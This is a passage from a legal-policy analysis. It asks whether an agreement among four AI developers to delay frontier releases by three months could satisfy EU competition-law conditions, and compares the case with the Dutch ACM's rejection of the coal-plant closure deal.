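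They would also have to satisfy the other conditions. The indispensability condition raises the same questions about milder measures as *Wouters* does. Some competition must remain, and it probably would.

### Compared with the coal plants

The Dutch electricity producers also agreed to stop something dangerous to the public, but they had far better evidence. The parties disputed some of ACM's inputs, such as fuel prices and closing dates. For an AI delay, there is no measured damage to start from, and reasonable people's estimates of the central probability differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

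The Netherlands also had national ceilings for two of the pollutants, which gave ACM a public standard for valuing the reductions. The AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, but neither it nor any other law sets a maximum acceptable chance of an AI catastrophe. The four companies would therefore be choosing the level of safety and what users would give up for it.

The benefits would also be spread more widely, which weakens the case for the agreement. The people who paid for cleaner Dutch air were largely the people who would breathe it, whereas a safer AI industry benefits the whole world, including billions of people who buy nothing from the four developers. In this respect the delay is more like the coal plants' carbon savings, which would also have benefited the whole world if they had been real.

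The EU's emissions cap would have cancelled the savings from the coal closures. Outsiders could also undo an AI delay, but this is less certain. Unused allowances can be sold to any power station in Europe, whereas few companies have the chips, data and skilled staff needed to build a frontier model. If the nearest outsider really is six months behind, a three-month delay would gain some time.

The AI developers' case is stronger in other ways. The catastrophe they want to prevent could do far more harm than the pollution from five power stations, and might be irreversible. Their restriction ends after three months, while the plants would have closed for good. The Netherlands had cheaper ways to clean its air, but developers can't buy an equivalent fix that makes an AI system safe. The lack of such a fix makes it easier to argue that developers need time, though not that all four must take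 it together.

ACM refused to give the coal producers the benefit of the doubt, even though the government backed their plan. An authority would have even less reason to give it to four developers whose main figure is a probability they estimated themselves.
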